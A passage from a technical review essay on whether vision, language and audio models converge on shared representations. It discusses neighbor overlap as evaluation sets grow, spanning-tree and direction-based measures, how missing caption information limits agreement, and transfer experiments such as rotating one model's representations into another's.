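For example, if *k* = 10 and *κ* = 2, an average of between one and three of an input's ten neighbors in one model are not among its neighbors in the other, so the expected overlap is between 0.7 and 0.9. The overlap thus depends on how many inputs are inside the neighborhood in one model but outside it in the other. As the set grows and *k* stays the same, the edge of the neighborhood moves closer to the input, and smaller differences between the models can move another input across it.

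A finer comparison doesn't necessarily lower the score. *From Plato to Aristotle* conjectures three possible outcomes as the evaluation set grows without limit. Overlap approaches 1 if the two representations differ only by a local rescaling of distances. It approaches a value between 0 and 1 if one is a smooth distortion of the other. It approaches 0 if one model separates inputs that the other places arbitrarily close together.

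The researchers measured overlap on nested sets of 256 to 16,384 photographs from COCO. They used the middle layers of the models and *k* = 10. For vision and language models, the median fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The slopes in the table come from plotting the logarithm of overlap against the logarithm of set size:

| Pairs compared | Median slope | Change when the set doubles |
|---|---|---|
| One language model, different random seeds (4 pairs) | −0.01 | −1% |
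| Two vision models (10 pairs) | −0.21 | −14% |
| A vision model and a language model (15 pairs) | −0.57 | −33% |
| Chance | −1.00 | −50% |

As the evaluation sets grew, overlap between modalities fell more slowly than the chance level, so it rose from about 2.3 times chance in the smallest set to 14 times in the largest. In the series that Koepke and colleagues measured, overlap fell by only about 18% each time the set doubled in size. However, they used the best-matching layers and switched from Wikipedia to web images for the largest sets.

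When *k* grew in proportion to the set, the COCO scores were nearly stable, as they had been for Koepke and colleagues. The median scores for *k* = 100 were within 4% of those for *k* = 10 when *k* was the same share of the set. The researchers then replaced the language models with sentence encoders, which are trained to represent sentences with similar meanings in similar ways. As they had predicted, the scores were again stable when *k* was a fixed share of the set.

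How high the scores are depends heavily on the choice of layer. With 1,024 photographs, using the last layer of the vision models instead of a middle one raised the median overlap with language models from 0.043 to 0.144, but overlap still fell as the set grew.

The theorem does not yet predict how fast overlap falls. *From Plato to Aristotle* tried to forecast the decline from measurements on 1,024 photographs, but none of its forecasting methods passed a preliminary check on artificial data. For vision and language models, the forecast slope was −0.24, less than half as steep as the measured slope.

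#### Where the two accounts agree

Koepke and colleagues also describe a fixed *k* as an increasingly fine measure as the set grows, so both studies agree on what the larger set changes. Both also find that scores are stable when *k* is a fixed share of the set, and that pairs of models from different modalities lose more agreement than pairs from the same modality. The change of scale can't fully explain the loss, because two runs of one language model went through the same change and lost almost no agreement. Vision and language models lose overlap because they disagree about which of several similar items is the most similar.

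The reply rules out the possibility that the agreement found among 1,024 pairs was spurious, because that agreement persists at the same share of the set.

How much the disagreement about similar items matters depends on which version of the Platonic hypothesis is being tested. The endpoint that Huh and colleagues derived requires agreement at every scale, and today's models are far from that. But the hypothesis is about the direction of change, so low agreement at a fine scale would be compatible with it if larger models agreed more at that scale. *From Plato to Aristotle* suggests measuring how agreement changes with model size at several shares of the evaluation set.

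### Spanning trees

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* raises a different objection to the Aristotelian hypothesis. Gröger and colleagues found a clear trend with neighbor overlap and a much weaker one with CKA after calibration, and concluded that convergence is local. But CKA, unlike neighbor overlap, covers the whole set and uses exact distances, and either difference could explain the weaker trend. Separating the two requires a measure that covers the whole set but ignores exact distances.

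They chose the overlap between minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree connects all the items in a set using the smallest total length of links. To build one, go through the pairs of items from the closest to the most distant, and link each pair unless earlier links already connect it. A tree for *n* items always has *n* − 1 links. For the five pictures in the earlier example, the trees might look like this:

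- Images: tiger – lion – zebra ——— locomotive – map
- Captions: zebra – lion – tiger ——— map – locomotive

In both trees, short links connect the three animals to one another and the locomotive to the map. A longer link joins the two groups. In the vision model it runs from the zebra to the locomotive, and in the language model from the tiger to the map. The trees have three of their four links in common, so their overlap is 0.75. In general, with *T* for a model's set of links,

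$$\text{tree overlap} = \frac{|T_A \cap T_B|}{n-1}$$

On the original 1,024 Wikipedia pairs, tree overlap was above chance for all 204 pairs of vision and language models, even after calibration. It generally rose with model size, much as neighbor overlap did, and the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the model pairs. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* concludes that models converge on global structure as well as local neighborhoods, if exact distances are ignored.

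#### Adding distances

The researchers then brought distances back in. They divided each model's distances by a typical large distance in that model and gave every shared link the weight

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_A - \log d_B|}{\tau}\right)$$

where *d* is the link's length in each model and *τ* sets the tolerance. A link of equal length in both models has a weight of 1. The table shows the weight of a link that is 10% longer in one model than in the other, and how much of each average score remained:

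| Tolerance *τ* | Weight at a 10% mismatch | Neighbor overlap remaining | Tree overlap remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The researchers acknowledge that a stricter tolerance always lowers the score, so the decline itself is weak evidence. They put more weight on the findings that neighbor overlap and tree overlap declined at almost the same rate and that the trend with model size weakened for both. They conclude that whether agreement takes distances into account matters more than whether it is local or global. The same pattern appeared for 143 pairs of video and text models, and with a different definition of distance that adapts to how the data vary around each item.

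At the strictest tolerances, however, the trend may weaken partly because there is too little data. On similar pairs of models, *From Plato to Aristotle* finds that two trees share only about 2% to 5% of their links. In a tree of 1,023 links, that is 20 to 50 links, and at a tolerance of 0.01 their combined weight would equal that of about one to three links. Even a real trend would be hard to detect in so few links. The results at looser tolerances are more informative. At *τ* = 0.1, the scores kept about as much as they would if every shared link had a mismatch of 10%. A mismatch of that size may not indicate close agreement, because distances between long lists of numbers often vary little, and when they do, a 10% match isn't very demanding.

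#### How much of a tree is global?

*From Plato to Aristotle* objects that most links in a spanning tree are local. The link from an item to its nearest neighbor always belongs to the tree. Otherwise, replacing one of the item's longer links with this one would shorten the tree. Only the remaining links, called bridges, join separate groups of nearest neighbors. In the five-picture example, all three shared links join nearest neighbors, and the two models differ on the only bridge. The tree overlap of 0.75 therefore reflects agreement on nearest neighbors, not on how the two groups connect.

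The researchers checked 136 pairs of vision and language models on 2,047 Wikipedia pairs. Of the links that two trees shared, a median of 87.5% joined nearest neighbors when comparing middle layers, and 88.9% when comparing last layers. Tree overlap therefore mostly measures the same thing as neighbor overlap with *k* = 1, which helps explain the correlation of 0.968.

The figure of about 88% is close to what a random selection of links would give, because nearest-neighbor links make up about 85% of each language model's tree. It shows that tree overlap is a poor measure of global structure, but not that models fail to share global structure.

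The bridges are better evidence that vision and language models agree to some extent on how groups of items connect. Typical overlap between bridges was 0.016 for middle layers and 0.035 for last layers, compared with about 0.001 by chance. The overlap was above chance in 93% of the pairs for middle layers and 100% for last layers.

It is unclear whether this agreement grows with model size. Across the five BLOOMZ models, the trend in bridge overlap was −0.16 for middle layers and 0.57 for last layers, and neither was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On the smaller set of 1,024 pairs, the last-layer trend was 0.72, which the researchers' own rule would have classified as genuine global convergence if they had not applied the correction. Two trees shared only about 5 bridges on average for middle layers and 11 for last layers, too few to settle the question. *What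 Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* is right that some global structure is shared, but its evidence that this structure converges comes mostly from nearest neighbors.

### Which agreement implies which

*From Plato to Aristotle* argues that several of these studies reach conflicting conclusions because their measures differ in strictness. It puts the measures in order by asking what else two models must agree on if they agree perfectly on one thing. The table starts with the strictest kind of agreement:

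| If two models agree exactly on | they must also agree on | Measure or claim |
|---|---|---|
| All distances | Distances up to a common factor | Endpoint derived by Huh and colleagues |
| Distances up to a common factor | The order of all distances | CKA |
| The order of all distances | Each item's ranking of the others, and the spanning tree | RSA with rank correlation |
| Each item's ranking of the others | The *k* nearest neighbors, for every *k* | |
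| The *k* nearest neighbors, for one *k* | Which items chains of such neighbors connect | Neighbor overlap |
| The spanning tree | None of the above | Tree overlap |

One of these implications also holds in reverse, because two models that share the *k* nearest neighbors of every item for every *k* must also rank the other items identically. The others hold in one direction only. With enough data, for example, the two idealized contrastive learners described earlier agree on the order of all distances but have a CKA below 1. In extreme cases, this kind of difference can bring CKA close to zero.

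Agreement on neighbors does not guarantee agreement on spanning trees, or vice versa. Suppose four points nearly form a rectangle, with left and right sides about 1 long and a top 2 long. The bottom is 2.1 long in one model and 1.9 in the other. From each corner, the other three are in the same order of distance in both models. But the spanning tree includes only the shorter of the two long sides, which is the top in the first model and the bottom in the second. The neighbor rankings are the same because they only compare distances from the same corner, and the top and bottom have no corner in common.

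Conversely, the spanning tree can stay the same when the nearest neighbors change. If four points lie on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a fifth is added at either −0.5 or −10, the tree links all five in order from left to right. With *k* = 2, however, the fifth point is among the two nearest neighbors of the point at 0 only when it is at −0.5.

Gröger and colleagues' neighbor and CKA results can both hold because exact agreement on CKA is the stricter requirement in this ordering. Koepke and colleagues changed the size of the evaluation set, so they tested the same kind of agreement at different distances.

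These implications hold only for exact agreement, and no real pair of vision and language models comes close to that at any level of the table. When agreement is partial, a high score on a strict measure doesn't guarantee a high score on a lenient one, so both have to be measured. For example, two unrelated models with very wide representations can have a CKA near 1 while their neighbor overlap is at chance.

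### Directions from one input to another

Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, propose a measure that compares neither neighbors nor distances. Two maps of a city may put the station at different places on the page, because one has different margins or a different direction for north. Once both maps face the same way, the direction from the station to the cathedral should still be the same. Likewise, if *a* and *b* are the representations of inputs *i* and *j* in two models, the researchers compute

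$$\cos(a_i - a_j,\; b_i - b_j)$$

The result is 1 if the step from *i* to *j* has the same direction in both models and 0 if the two directions are perpendicular.

This requires common coordinates, so the researchers reduce both representations to the same number of dimensions, rescale them so that every dimension varies equally (whitening), and rotate one to best fit the other. They find the rotation on one part of the data and test it on another, so a good score can't come merely from fitting the test items.

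They compared 25 vision models and 19 language models using captioned photographs from Flickr. They also compared concepts, each of which they represented by the average of its members. As a contrast, they measured the cosine between the two models' representations of the same item, here called position:

| Models compared | Photographs and captions: direction | Photographs and captions: position | Concepts: direction | Concepts: position |
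|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vision models | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Two language models | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| A vision and a language model | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.25 |

Agreement on directions was close to zero for networks with random weights. This is an advantage over CKA, on which untrained language models can score higher than trained ones. The agreement between trained models therefore probably comes from learning. Agreement on directions also increased with model size. The agreement doesn't seem to depend on training with captions, since a DINO vision model agreed with Llama-3-8B about as well (0.306) as a CLIP model did (0.311).

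Shang and colleagues conclude that models share the directions between inputs more than their positions. But much of the difference between the two scores probably comes from how they define position. They add each model's average representation back in before they compare positions, whereas the average cancels out of any difference between two inputs. Expanding the inner product of the two steps shows what happens without the averages:

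$$\langle a_i - a_j,\, b_i - b_j\rangle = \langle a_i, b_i\rangle + \langle a_j, b_j\rangle - \langle a_i, b_j\rangle - \langle a_j, b_i\rangle$$

If both models' averages are zero, the last two terms cancel out over many random pairs of inputs, leaving twice the agreement on positions. The squared lengths of the steps are also about twice those of the positions, so the factors of two cancel. The score for directions is therefore roughly the score for positions with the averages removed.

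One of their controls suggests that the models' average representations matter a great deal. The offset between the two models' representations of an item pointed in nearly the same direction for every item, with cosines of 0.87 to 0.96, even in untrained networks. One would expect this if the difference between the averages were much larger than the differences between items.

Shang and colleagues' training experiments fit this explanation too. When they trained a CLIP model further to classify ImageNet photographs, the position score between the old and new versions changed by less than 0.05, but the direction score fell from 1.0 to 0.72 in the deep layers. The further training could have rearranged the photographs' representations considerably while barely changing their average, which would leave the position score almost unchanged.

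Whitening also removes differences in how strongly two models stretch each direction, which neighbor overlap and CKA still register. Two models that encode the same information with different geometry can therefore get a high score. In the earlier linear example, the training tasks did not determine how strongly a model stretched each direction. High agreement on directions is thus better evidence that models encode the same content than that they arrange it in the same way.

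The results are compatible with the collapse that Koepke and colleagues found in large sets. Two inputs chosen at random are usually very different, so the step between them mostly reflects coarse distinctions, such as between a dog and a street. Averaging over the members of a concept removes still more detail, which may explain why concepts score higher. Shang and colleagues didn't measure neighbor overlap or CKA on the same models, and none of their models was among the largest available. They suggest that future work compare similar inputs, such as two breeds of dog, which would test whether vision and language models also agree on fine distinctions.

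## Information that one modality has and another lacks

Two models can't arrive at the same representation if one of them never receives information that the other does. Vision and language models, for example, may disagree about fine distinctions because captions leave them out. Huh and colleagues raise this objection themselves, asking whether language can really describe the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, and how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech," an example they credit to an anonymous reviewer.

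The PMI derivation avoids the problem by assuming one-to-one observations. For real data, Huh and colleagues suggest a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which representations converge if both inputs are rich enough and both models are large enough. Otherwise, the information shared by the inputs and the capacity of each model limit how closely the representations can align. They leave open whether this limit matters in practice. CLIP's training rewards only what images and captions have in common, yet it still does very well on purely visual tasks.

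### How shared information limits agreement

Take four equally common scenes again: a beach, a harbor, a street and a station. A picture that identifies the scene carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information. Suppose the captions say only "coast" or "city." The information that picture *X* and caption *Y* share is then

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y) = 2 - 1 = 1 \text{ bit}$$

where *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about the scene before reading the caption and *H*(*X* | *Y*) is what remains afterward.

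The beach and the harbor have the same caption, so a language model of any size gives them the same vector. A vision model might place the street closer to the harbor than to the beach, since the street and the harbor both have buildings. With *k* = 2, the street's neighbors in the vision model are then the station and the harbor. In the language model, the station also comes first, but the beach and the harbor tie for second. If the tie is broken at random, the harbor is chosen half the time, so the expected overlap for the street is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75.

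The limit is much lower when many pictures share a caption. Suppose 1,000 pictures fall into ten groups of 100, with one caption per group, and a vision model places each picture's ten nearest neighbors inside its group. A language model can't distinguish pictures with identical captions, so at best its ten neighbors are a random selection from the other 99 in the group. The highest expected overlap for any language model is therefore 10/99, or about 0.10, which is ten times chance.

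The vision model could remove the disagreement by giving the beach and the harbor the same vector too, but then it couldn't tell them apart. The limit therefore applies only to models that represent information that the other modality lacks.

Trivial conversions, such as writing out pixel values as text or turning a sentence into an image, can give both modalities the same information. Koepke and colleagues point out that these conversions lose the structure that makes each modality useful.

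### Varying how much two inputs share

Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, tested the limit on artificial data. Each example had some features shared by both modalities and others unique to one. The researchers scrambled the second modality with a one-to-one transformation, which made it look different without losing information. They trained a separate network on each modality to predict a label. They kept the number of features that determined the label fixed and varied how many were unique to one modality.

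The highest CKA between the two networks fell as more of these features became unique. When the label depended mostly on shared features, deeper networks could compensate for the scrambling, so agreement rose with depth. With many unique features, extra depth made little difference. Larger models can overcome differences in how the same information is presented, but they can't make up for a lack of shared information.

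Tjandrasuwita and colleagues then corrupted the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs by deleting random characters from the captions and replacing random pixels with noise. The highest overlap between language models and DINOv2 fell as the corruption increased. At 5% corruption, more capable language models still agreed more with DINOv2, but at 25% and 45% this correlation disappeared. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the artificial data, because text with a quarter of its characters missing is unlike what the models normally read, so they may fail to use information that is still there. At the higher levels, some of the smaller BLOOM models did better than all the others, which suggests that the corruption disrupted the models as well as removing information.

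They also trained networks on real datasets and measured how the networks' performance correlated with their agreement across modalities. For pictures of digits and recordings of spoken digits, either of which identifies the digit, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.97. For recognizing emotions in videos, where words, voice and face each provide different information, they ranged from −0.15 to −0.37. Better models therefore don't always agree more, even when they learn from the same events.

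### Longer captions

Huh and colleagues ran the first test with real captions in their 2024 paper. They took images with long descriptions and had Llama 3 summarize each description at several lengths. Agreement between vision and language models rose with caption length.

Herbst and colleagues found the same when they shortened the DOCCI captions to between 10% and 75% of their length. Shorter captions lowered the overlap but left the ranking of the model pairs largely unchanged. One full caption describes a black teddy bear's tan paws, its tattered red bow, the ping-pong paddle by its arm and the shadows on the wall. The shortest version keeps the bear, its hat and bow, and "a paddle and cube game" nearby.

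With full DOCCI captions, DINO vision models and separately trained text-embedding models had an overlap above 0.3, about twice the best 2024 score on the Wikipedia captions. CLIP's two encoders scored 0.292, but CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens at a time, so Herbst and colleagues had to split long captions and average the parts. Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, which was also trained to connect images with text, scored 0.445. The captions evidently allow more agreement than the separately trained models achieve. But joint training may also have made Qwen's image encoder discard details that captions omit, so the difference doesn't show how much of the captions' information the other models fail to use.

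Koepke and colleagues replaced the original Wikipedia captions with descriptions that Gemini, an AI model, wrote from the images. As the descriptions became longer, RSA between vision and language models rose from 0.48 to 0.64, with little gain beyond about 250 words. The original captions gave a lower score than even the shortest descriptions. Language models also agreed less with each other on the original captions, scoring 0.75 for two models from different families, compared with 0.92 to 0.99 on Gemini's descriptions. Gröger and colleagues used the original captions for their calibrated scores, which therefore probably understate how similar vision and language models can be.

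All these tests start with pictures and measure how much of each picture the text captures. They are better at testing whether text lacks information that images contain, as in the eclipse example, than the reverse, because few captions express anything as abstract as a belief in free speech.

### Several captions for one picture

In ordinary data, many captions can fit the same picture, and many pictures the same caption. Koepke and colleagues tested how this affects neighbor overlap, using a dataset with 11 generated captions for each real image and 12 generated images for each text prompt. They started with one match per item and gradually added the others. With *k* = 10 nearest neighbors, overlap fell from 0.110 to 0.008 as they added captions and from 0.119 to 0.012 as they added images.

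Most of this fall would occur even if the two models agreed perfectly. If each prompt has 12 images, an image's ten nearest neighbors may all be other images made from the same prompt. The prompt itself appears only once in the text data, because the researchers remove duplicates, so its ten nearest neighbors are all other prompts. The two lists then have nothing in common, even though neither model has made a mistake.

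Koepke and colleagues therefore attribute the fall to a limitation of the measure. On the same data, CKA and RSA hardly changed. CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 as they added images and between 0.47 and 0.50 as they added captions. A version of neighbor overlap that counts every item within a fixed distance as a neighbor, and treats all images of one prompt as a single item, also remained stable.

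The problem also occurs in natural data. In the English part of WIT, 7.1% of captions belong to more than one image and 24.6% of images have more than one caption. Overlap also fell when the researchers used these repetitions. The original experiment largely avoided the problem by giving each image one caption, which made high scores easier to obtain. But the many-to-many tests don't show that the agreement it found was false.

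### How close vision and language models come to the agreement within one modality

Longer captions raise agreement, but a score needs an upper point of comparison. Koepke and colleagues used the agreement between vision models on the same images. They had Gemini caption ImageNet photographs at several lengths and compared DINOv2 with 12 language models. Agreement stopped rising at 100 to 250 words, well below the level for two vision models. With longer captions, it came to the following shares of that level:

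| Measure | Vision–language agreement as a share of vision–vision agreement |
|---|---|
| CKA | 83–92% |
| RSA, all images | 51–58% |
| RSA, images within one class | 77–85% |
| RSA, class averages | about 84% (0.79 against 0.94) |

CKA and RSA differ so much because CKA gives most weight to the directions along which the inputs vary most:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \sum_{i,j} \hat\lambda^A_i\, \hat\lambda^B_j\, (u^A_i \cdot u^B_j)^2$$

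Here *u* is the pattern of values that the inputs take along one direction. The weight *λ̂* is that direction's variance, rescaled so that each model's squared weights sum to 1. If two models each have two directions, with variances of 10 and 1, and they share the first pattern but their second patterns are uncorrelated, their CKA is 100/101, or about 0.99. RSA with rank correlation counts every pair of inputs equally, and small differences along weak directions can reorder pairs with nearly equal distances.

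When Koepke and colleagues kept only the three strongest directions of DINOv2 and a language model, RSA was 0.75. As they added the remaining directions, RSA fell to 0.55, while CKA changed by only 0.01. For two models of the same modality, RSA barely fell.

They interpret this as the same split they saw in their enlarged evaluation sets, where coarse structure is shared and fine structure differs. The within-class result fits this poorly, because agreement within a class is closer to the level for vision models than agreement over all images is. Fewer than one in a thousand of the pairs in the overall score come from the same class, so that score depends mainly on distances between individual images of different things, such as whether a particular teapot is closer to a particular trout or a particular truck. Huh and colleagues could reply that many of these distances matter as little as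 the one between an orange and Bill Gates.

### Missing information or a different arrangement

The remaining gap may exist because the captions lack information that the vision model uses, or because the language model arranges the same information differently. Even if the captions in the four-scene world named every scene, and so carried the full 2 bits, a language model could place the harbor nearest the beach while a vision model placed it nearest the street.

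The gains from longer captions are good evidence that missing information explains part of the gap. Koepke and colleagues attribute the rest to differences in how the modalities arrange their representations. They argue that richer captions would have closed the gap if missing descriptions were the cause. They also argue that each modality represents its own fine structure consistently, since models of the same modality agree on it.

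This argument is incomplete, because a 500-word caption may still omit the exact pose, texture or lighting that a vision model uses to sort photographs. Agreement within a modality doesn't settle the matter either. Language models could agree with one another because they all respond to a caption's phrasing, while vision models agree because they all respond to details that no caption mentions. The two groups would still disagree with each other because their information differs. Koepke and colleagues suggest that future work test this more directly by checking whether a system can reconstruct an image from a text description without loss.

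Comparisons that keep the captions fixed give better evidence that arrangement matters. *Unimodal Augmentation-based SSL Objectives Induce Cross-Modal Alignment* (Mashiah, Talmon and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 text models with DINOv2. Some had learned to represent a text and an altered version of it similarly, which encourages a model to ignore wording. These models agreed more with DINOv2 than next-token predictors of similar size did, and often more than much larger ones. All the models read the same captions, so information missing from the captions can't explain the difference.

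Mashiah and colleagues also measured how well each model placed paraphrases close together and unrelated texts far apart. On COCO, the rank correlation between this ability and overlap with a vision model averaged 0.85 across 14 vision models, compared with −0.05 for model size. Much of the 0.85 correlation may come from the difference between the two kinds of training, and pooling the families can hide an effect of size within each one. Mashiah and colleagues also prove that agreement approaches its maximum as this kind of training loss approaches zero in both modalities. At zero loss, however, any two unrelated inputs would have a similarity of zero, so all scenes would be equally far apart, as in the uninformative solution that Li described for JEPAs.

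*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* finds that sparse features often agree better across modalities than the original representations do. Extracting these features adds no information about the input, so this result also favors the explanation that the representations arrange information differently. The paper points to a third cause of disagreement, too little training data. Language models agree more on common words than on rare ones, so some of the disagreement may be noise that more data would reduce.

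### Video: more captions, more frames and the order of events

Zhu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Reflections*, extended the Wikipedia experiment to 1,024 ten-second clips, each with ten captions by different people. Using all ten captions instead of one raised overlap by about 60% on average, without any retraining. More frames helped too, especially for models trained on video. The researchers fitted the scores with

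$$\text{score} = S_\infty - \left(C_f\, n_f^{-\alpha} + C_c\, n_c^{-\beta}\right)$$

where *n*_f is the number of frames and *n*_c the number of captions. The other symbols are fitted constants, and *S*_∞ is the score that the formula predicts for unlimited frames and captions. For the video model VideoMAEv2 and the language model Gemma 2, the formula gives 0.26 for 16 frames and one caption, 0.38 for 16 frames and ten captions, and a limit of 0.41. For DINOv2, the limit is 0.37.

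Zhu and colleagues conclude that scores in earlier work were low largely because the test data was poor. This partly answers the question Huh and colleagues left open about their score of 0.16. The limits are extrapolations, but they suggest that more captions of the same kind would not bring agreement close to 1.

Another of their experiments shows that more text can raise the overlap without adding information. They had Gemini rewrite one long caption as ten short ones, each covering some of the original details, and told it not to add anything. As few as three of the short captions together gave a higher overlap than the original, presumably because the rewriting puts more emphasis on the main subject. In their example, a caption about making a burger praises the video as a great tutorial, while nearly every short version includes the word "burger". Some of the benefit of ten human captions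 may also come from repetition.

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the models represent the order of events, using simple clips with captions such as "a red square appears after a blue square." Each clip has three close relatives with the same colors, and many pairs of models agreed almost perfectly with *k* = 3, but not with *k* = 1 or 2. The language models placed a caption closest to the one with the colors swapped, which describes the opposite order, rather than to "a blue square appears before a red square," which means the same thing. The caption fully states the order of events, so the language models don't lack the information. Their representations, at least in the layers the researchers used, give more weight to shared words than to shared meaning. This is the clearest example of a difference in arrangement, though only for very simple clips.

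With realistic videos, overlap fell only slightly when captions described the events in the wrong order. It fell more for the video models that agreed most with the language model, so those video models may represent order somewhat better.

### Audio

An earlier study, *What Do Language Models Hear?* (2024), trained linear maps to bring a language model's representation of an object close to an audio model's representation of its sound, then tested the maps on kinds of objects left out of training. Huh and colleagues cite the result as evidence that the two kinds of model are roughly aligned up to a linear transformation. Such a map can show that text representations contain information about sounds. But because it can also stretch and remix those representations, it doesn't show that the two models arrange sounds alike.

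Direct comparisons give little sign that better language models agree more with audio models. Koepke and colleagues found an essentially flat trend on 1,000 sound clips, and only a slight upward one for video. They suspect that the audio captions are too short. Mashiah and colleagues compared their 24 text models with 15 audio models on two other sets of captioned sounds. The correlation between text model size and overlap was again close to zero, at 0.05 and −0.08. The correlation between a text model's ability to bring paraphrases together and overlap was much higher, at 0.92 and 0.80. Within the limits of the captions, what a text model learns to ignore seems to matter more than its size for agreement with audio models, as it did for images.

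## Using one model's representations in another

The agreement scores discussed so far only compare two models' representations. A transfer test replaces one model's representation with another's and checks whether the model receiving it still works. Model stitching is an early example, but its connecting layer learns from the task, so that layer may account for some of the performance. Newer tests use a simpler connector or don't use matched examples.

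Similarity scores can be high even when a tool trained on one model's representations fails on another's. A post titled *Features of SAEs are universal* compared the features that sparse autoencoders found in separate training runs of Pythia, a language model. Sparse autoencoders break a representation down into features, only a few of which are active at once. The features from different runs matched with an average cosine similarity of over 0.9, but one run's autoencoder reconstructed another run's representations worse than guessing the average would have. Applying a single rotation raised the reconstruction scores to between 0.85 and 0.99.

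### Swapping France for Germany

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Plato’s Key*, tested whether a rotation is also enough to make one language model's representations usable in another. The recipient model normally completes the prompt "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin." The researchers took a second model's representation of the token "France" at one layer, rotated and rescaled it, and substituted it for the recipient's representation of "Germany." The recipient then answered "Paris."

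The design relies on an account of how language models recall facts, in which early and middle layers build a representation of the subject at its last token, and later layers use that representation as a key to look up the answer in the model's weights. Cheng and colleagues transferred only this representation, so the recipient model had to look up the answer in its own weights.

To fit the rotation, they used fewer than 5,000 facts that both models recall. Each fact gives a matched pair of representations, one from the donor, *A*, and one from the recipient, *B*. The map from one to the other is

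$$\hat z_B = \mu_B + s\,R\,(z_A - \mu_A)$$

where each *μ* is a model's average representation, *R* is the rotation that brings the donor's centered representations closest to the recipient's, and *s* matches their overall spread. *R* comes from a single matrix calculation, without any training. It may include a mirror reflection, and it can also connect models whose representations differ in length.

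Suppose the donor's centered representations of France, Japan and Brazil are (1, 0), (0, 2) and (−1, −2), and the recipient's are (0, 3), (−6, 0) and (6, −3). Rotating the first set a quarter turn counterclockwise and multiplying by 3 gives the second. If the donor represents Peru as (2, 1), the same map gives (−3, 6). The real test is whether the recipient can use that point as Peru, since Peru was not used to fit the map. Cheng and colleagues likewise tested their map on subjects they had not used to fit it or to choose the layers.

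Balestriero and LeCun's theorem predicts that two models' representations agree up to a rotation. They also prove that if the agreement is exact, *k* matched inputs are generally enough to determine a rotation in *k* dimensions. Language models of this size typically use a few thousand numbers per token, so one would expect to need roughly a few thousand facts.

#### How often the swap worked

The study covered 20 pairs drawn from 12 models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters, and 8,800 facts of 16 kinds, such as capitals and authors. The swap produced the donor's answer in a median of 41% of cases, ranging from 34% to 46% across pairs. Random rotations and other controls never exceeded 2.2%. Even the recipient's own representation of "France" changed the answer only 55% of the time, presumably because later tokens had already picked up information about Germany at earlier layers. The rotated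 representation did about three quarters as well.

More flexible maps rarely did better than the rotation. Ridge regression, which can stretch and remix the numbers in a representation, did better in one pair and worse in 11. With its output rescaled, it did better in four and worse in three, so it probably lost mainly because it shrank the representations. Equalizing how much each direction varies before rotating helped in two pairs and hurt in five. These results are better evidence of shared geometry than a successful general linear map would be, because a rotation with one overall scale preserves the proportions of all distances.

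Rotations also work in sequence. Rotating from model A to model B and then to model C kept a median of 99% of the accuracy of rotating directly from A to C. If each rotation introduced a separate error, two should do noticeably worse than one, so B seems to contain what A and C share. When the swap used only the 256 directions along which each model's representations vary most, it kept 74% of its accuracy.

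The swap may have transferred more than a key. The words "The capital of" come before the country, so the donor's representation of "France" could already contain "Paris." This matters most for another result, in which the swap recovered 18% of the facts that a recipient stores but fails to recall. The controls recovered at most 1.1%, according to EconoTimes' *Stanford Team Uses Plato’s Key to Transfer AI Signals* (2026). Cheng and colleagues suggest that recall can fail because the key is ineffective, even though the model has stored the fact. But if the donor's representation contains the answer, the recipient may be using that answer instead of retrieving its own. That would still require the two models to represent the answer in compatible ways.

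#### Larger donors did not work better

Seven of the 20 pairs had the same recipient, Llama-3.1-8B, which gives a rough check on whether transfer improves with size:

| Donor | Parameters (billions) | Success with donor's representation | Success with Llama's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.1-2B | 2 | 38% | 57% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 | 45% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 7 | 44% | 54% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9 | 41% | 51% |
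| GLM-4-9B | 9 | 46% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14 | 40% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 27 | 35% | 50% |

The last column varies because each pair has its own set of facts that both models recall. The experiment provides no evidence that larger donors work better, and the largest did worst, but seven donors from six families are too few to rule out an effect of size. Belonging to the same family doesn't guarantee a better result either, since Qwen2.5-14B to Qwen2.5-7B reached only 37%.

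### Translating between text models without matched texts

Cheng and colleagues had to know which representations belonged together. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced vec2vec, a method for translating between embedding models without this information. Embedding models, used mostly for search, represent a whole text as one vector. Vec2vec takes a million vectors from one model and a million from another, computed from different texts. It learns to translate each model's vectors into a shared space and from there into the other model's space.

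Training has no correct translations to compare against, so it relies on indirect requirements. A second network is trained to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, and the translator is trained to make them indistinguishable. Translating a vector into the other space and back should return the original vector, and translation should preserve the inner products between the vectors of different texts. In a test on one pair of models, removing either of these last two requirements reduced accuracy from 91% to zero.

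Jha and colleagues measured accuracy by checking whether the nearest of 8,192 real vectors to each translated vector came from the same text. For models built on different base networks, it did for 82% to 100% of texts. When they compared the raw vectors instead, almost none matched. Three of the models shared a base network, BERT, and their raw vectors already matched at least 99% of the time, so high scores for those pairs are weak evidence for the method.

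Accuracy was much lower on medical records, a kind of text not used in training, ranging from 1% to 60% for models with different base networks. Training was also unreliable. For two unrelated models, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy within a fixed training budget, compared with 14 of 15 for two related models. Jha and colleagues reported the best of several runs, so anyone without the true pairs would need another way to identify a successful run.

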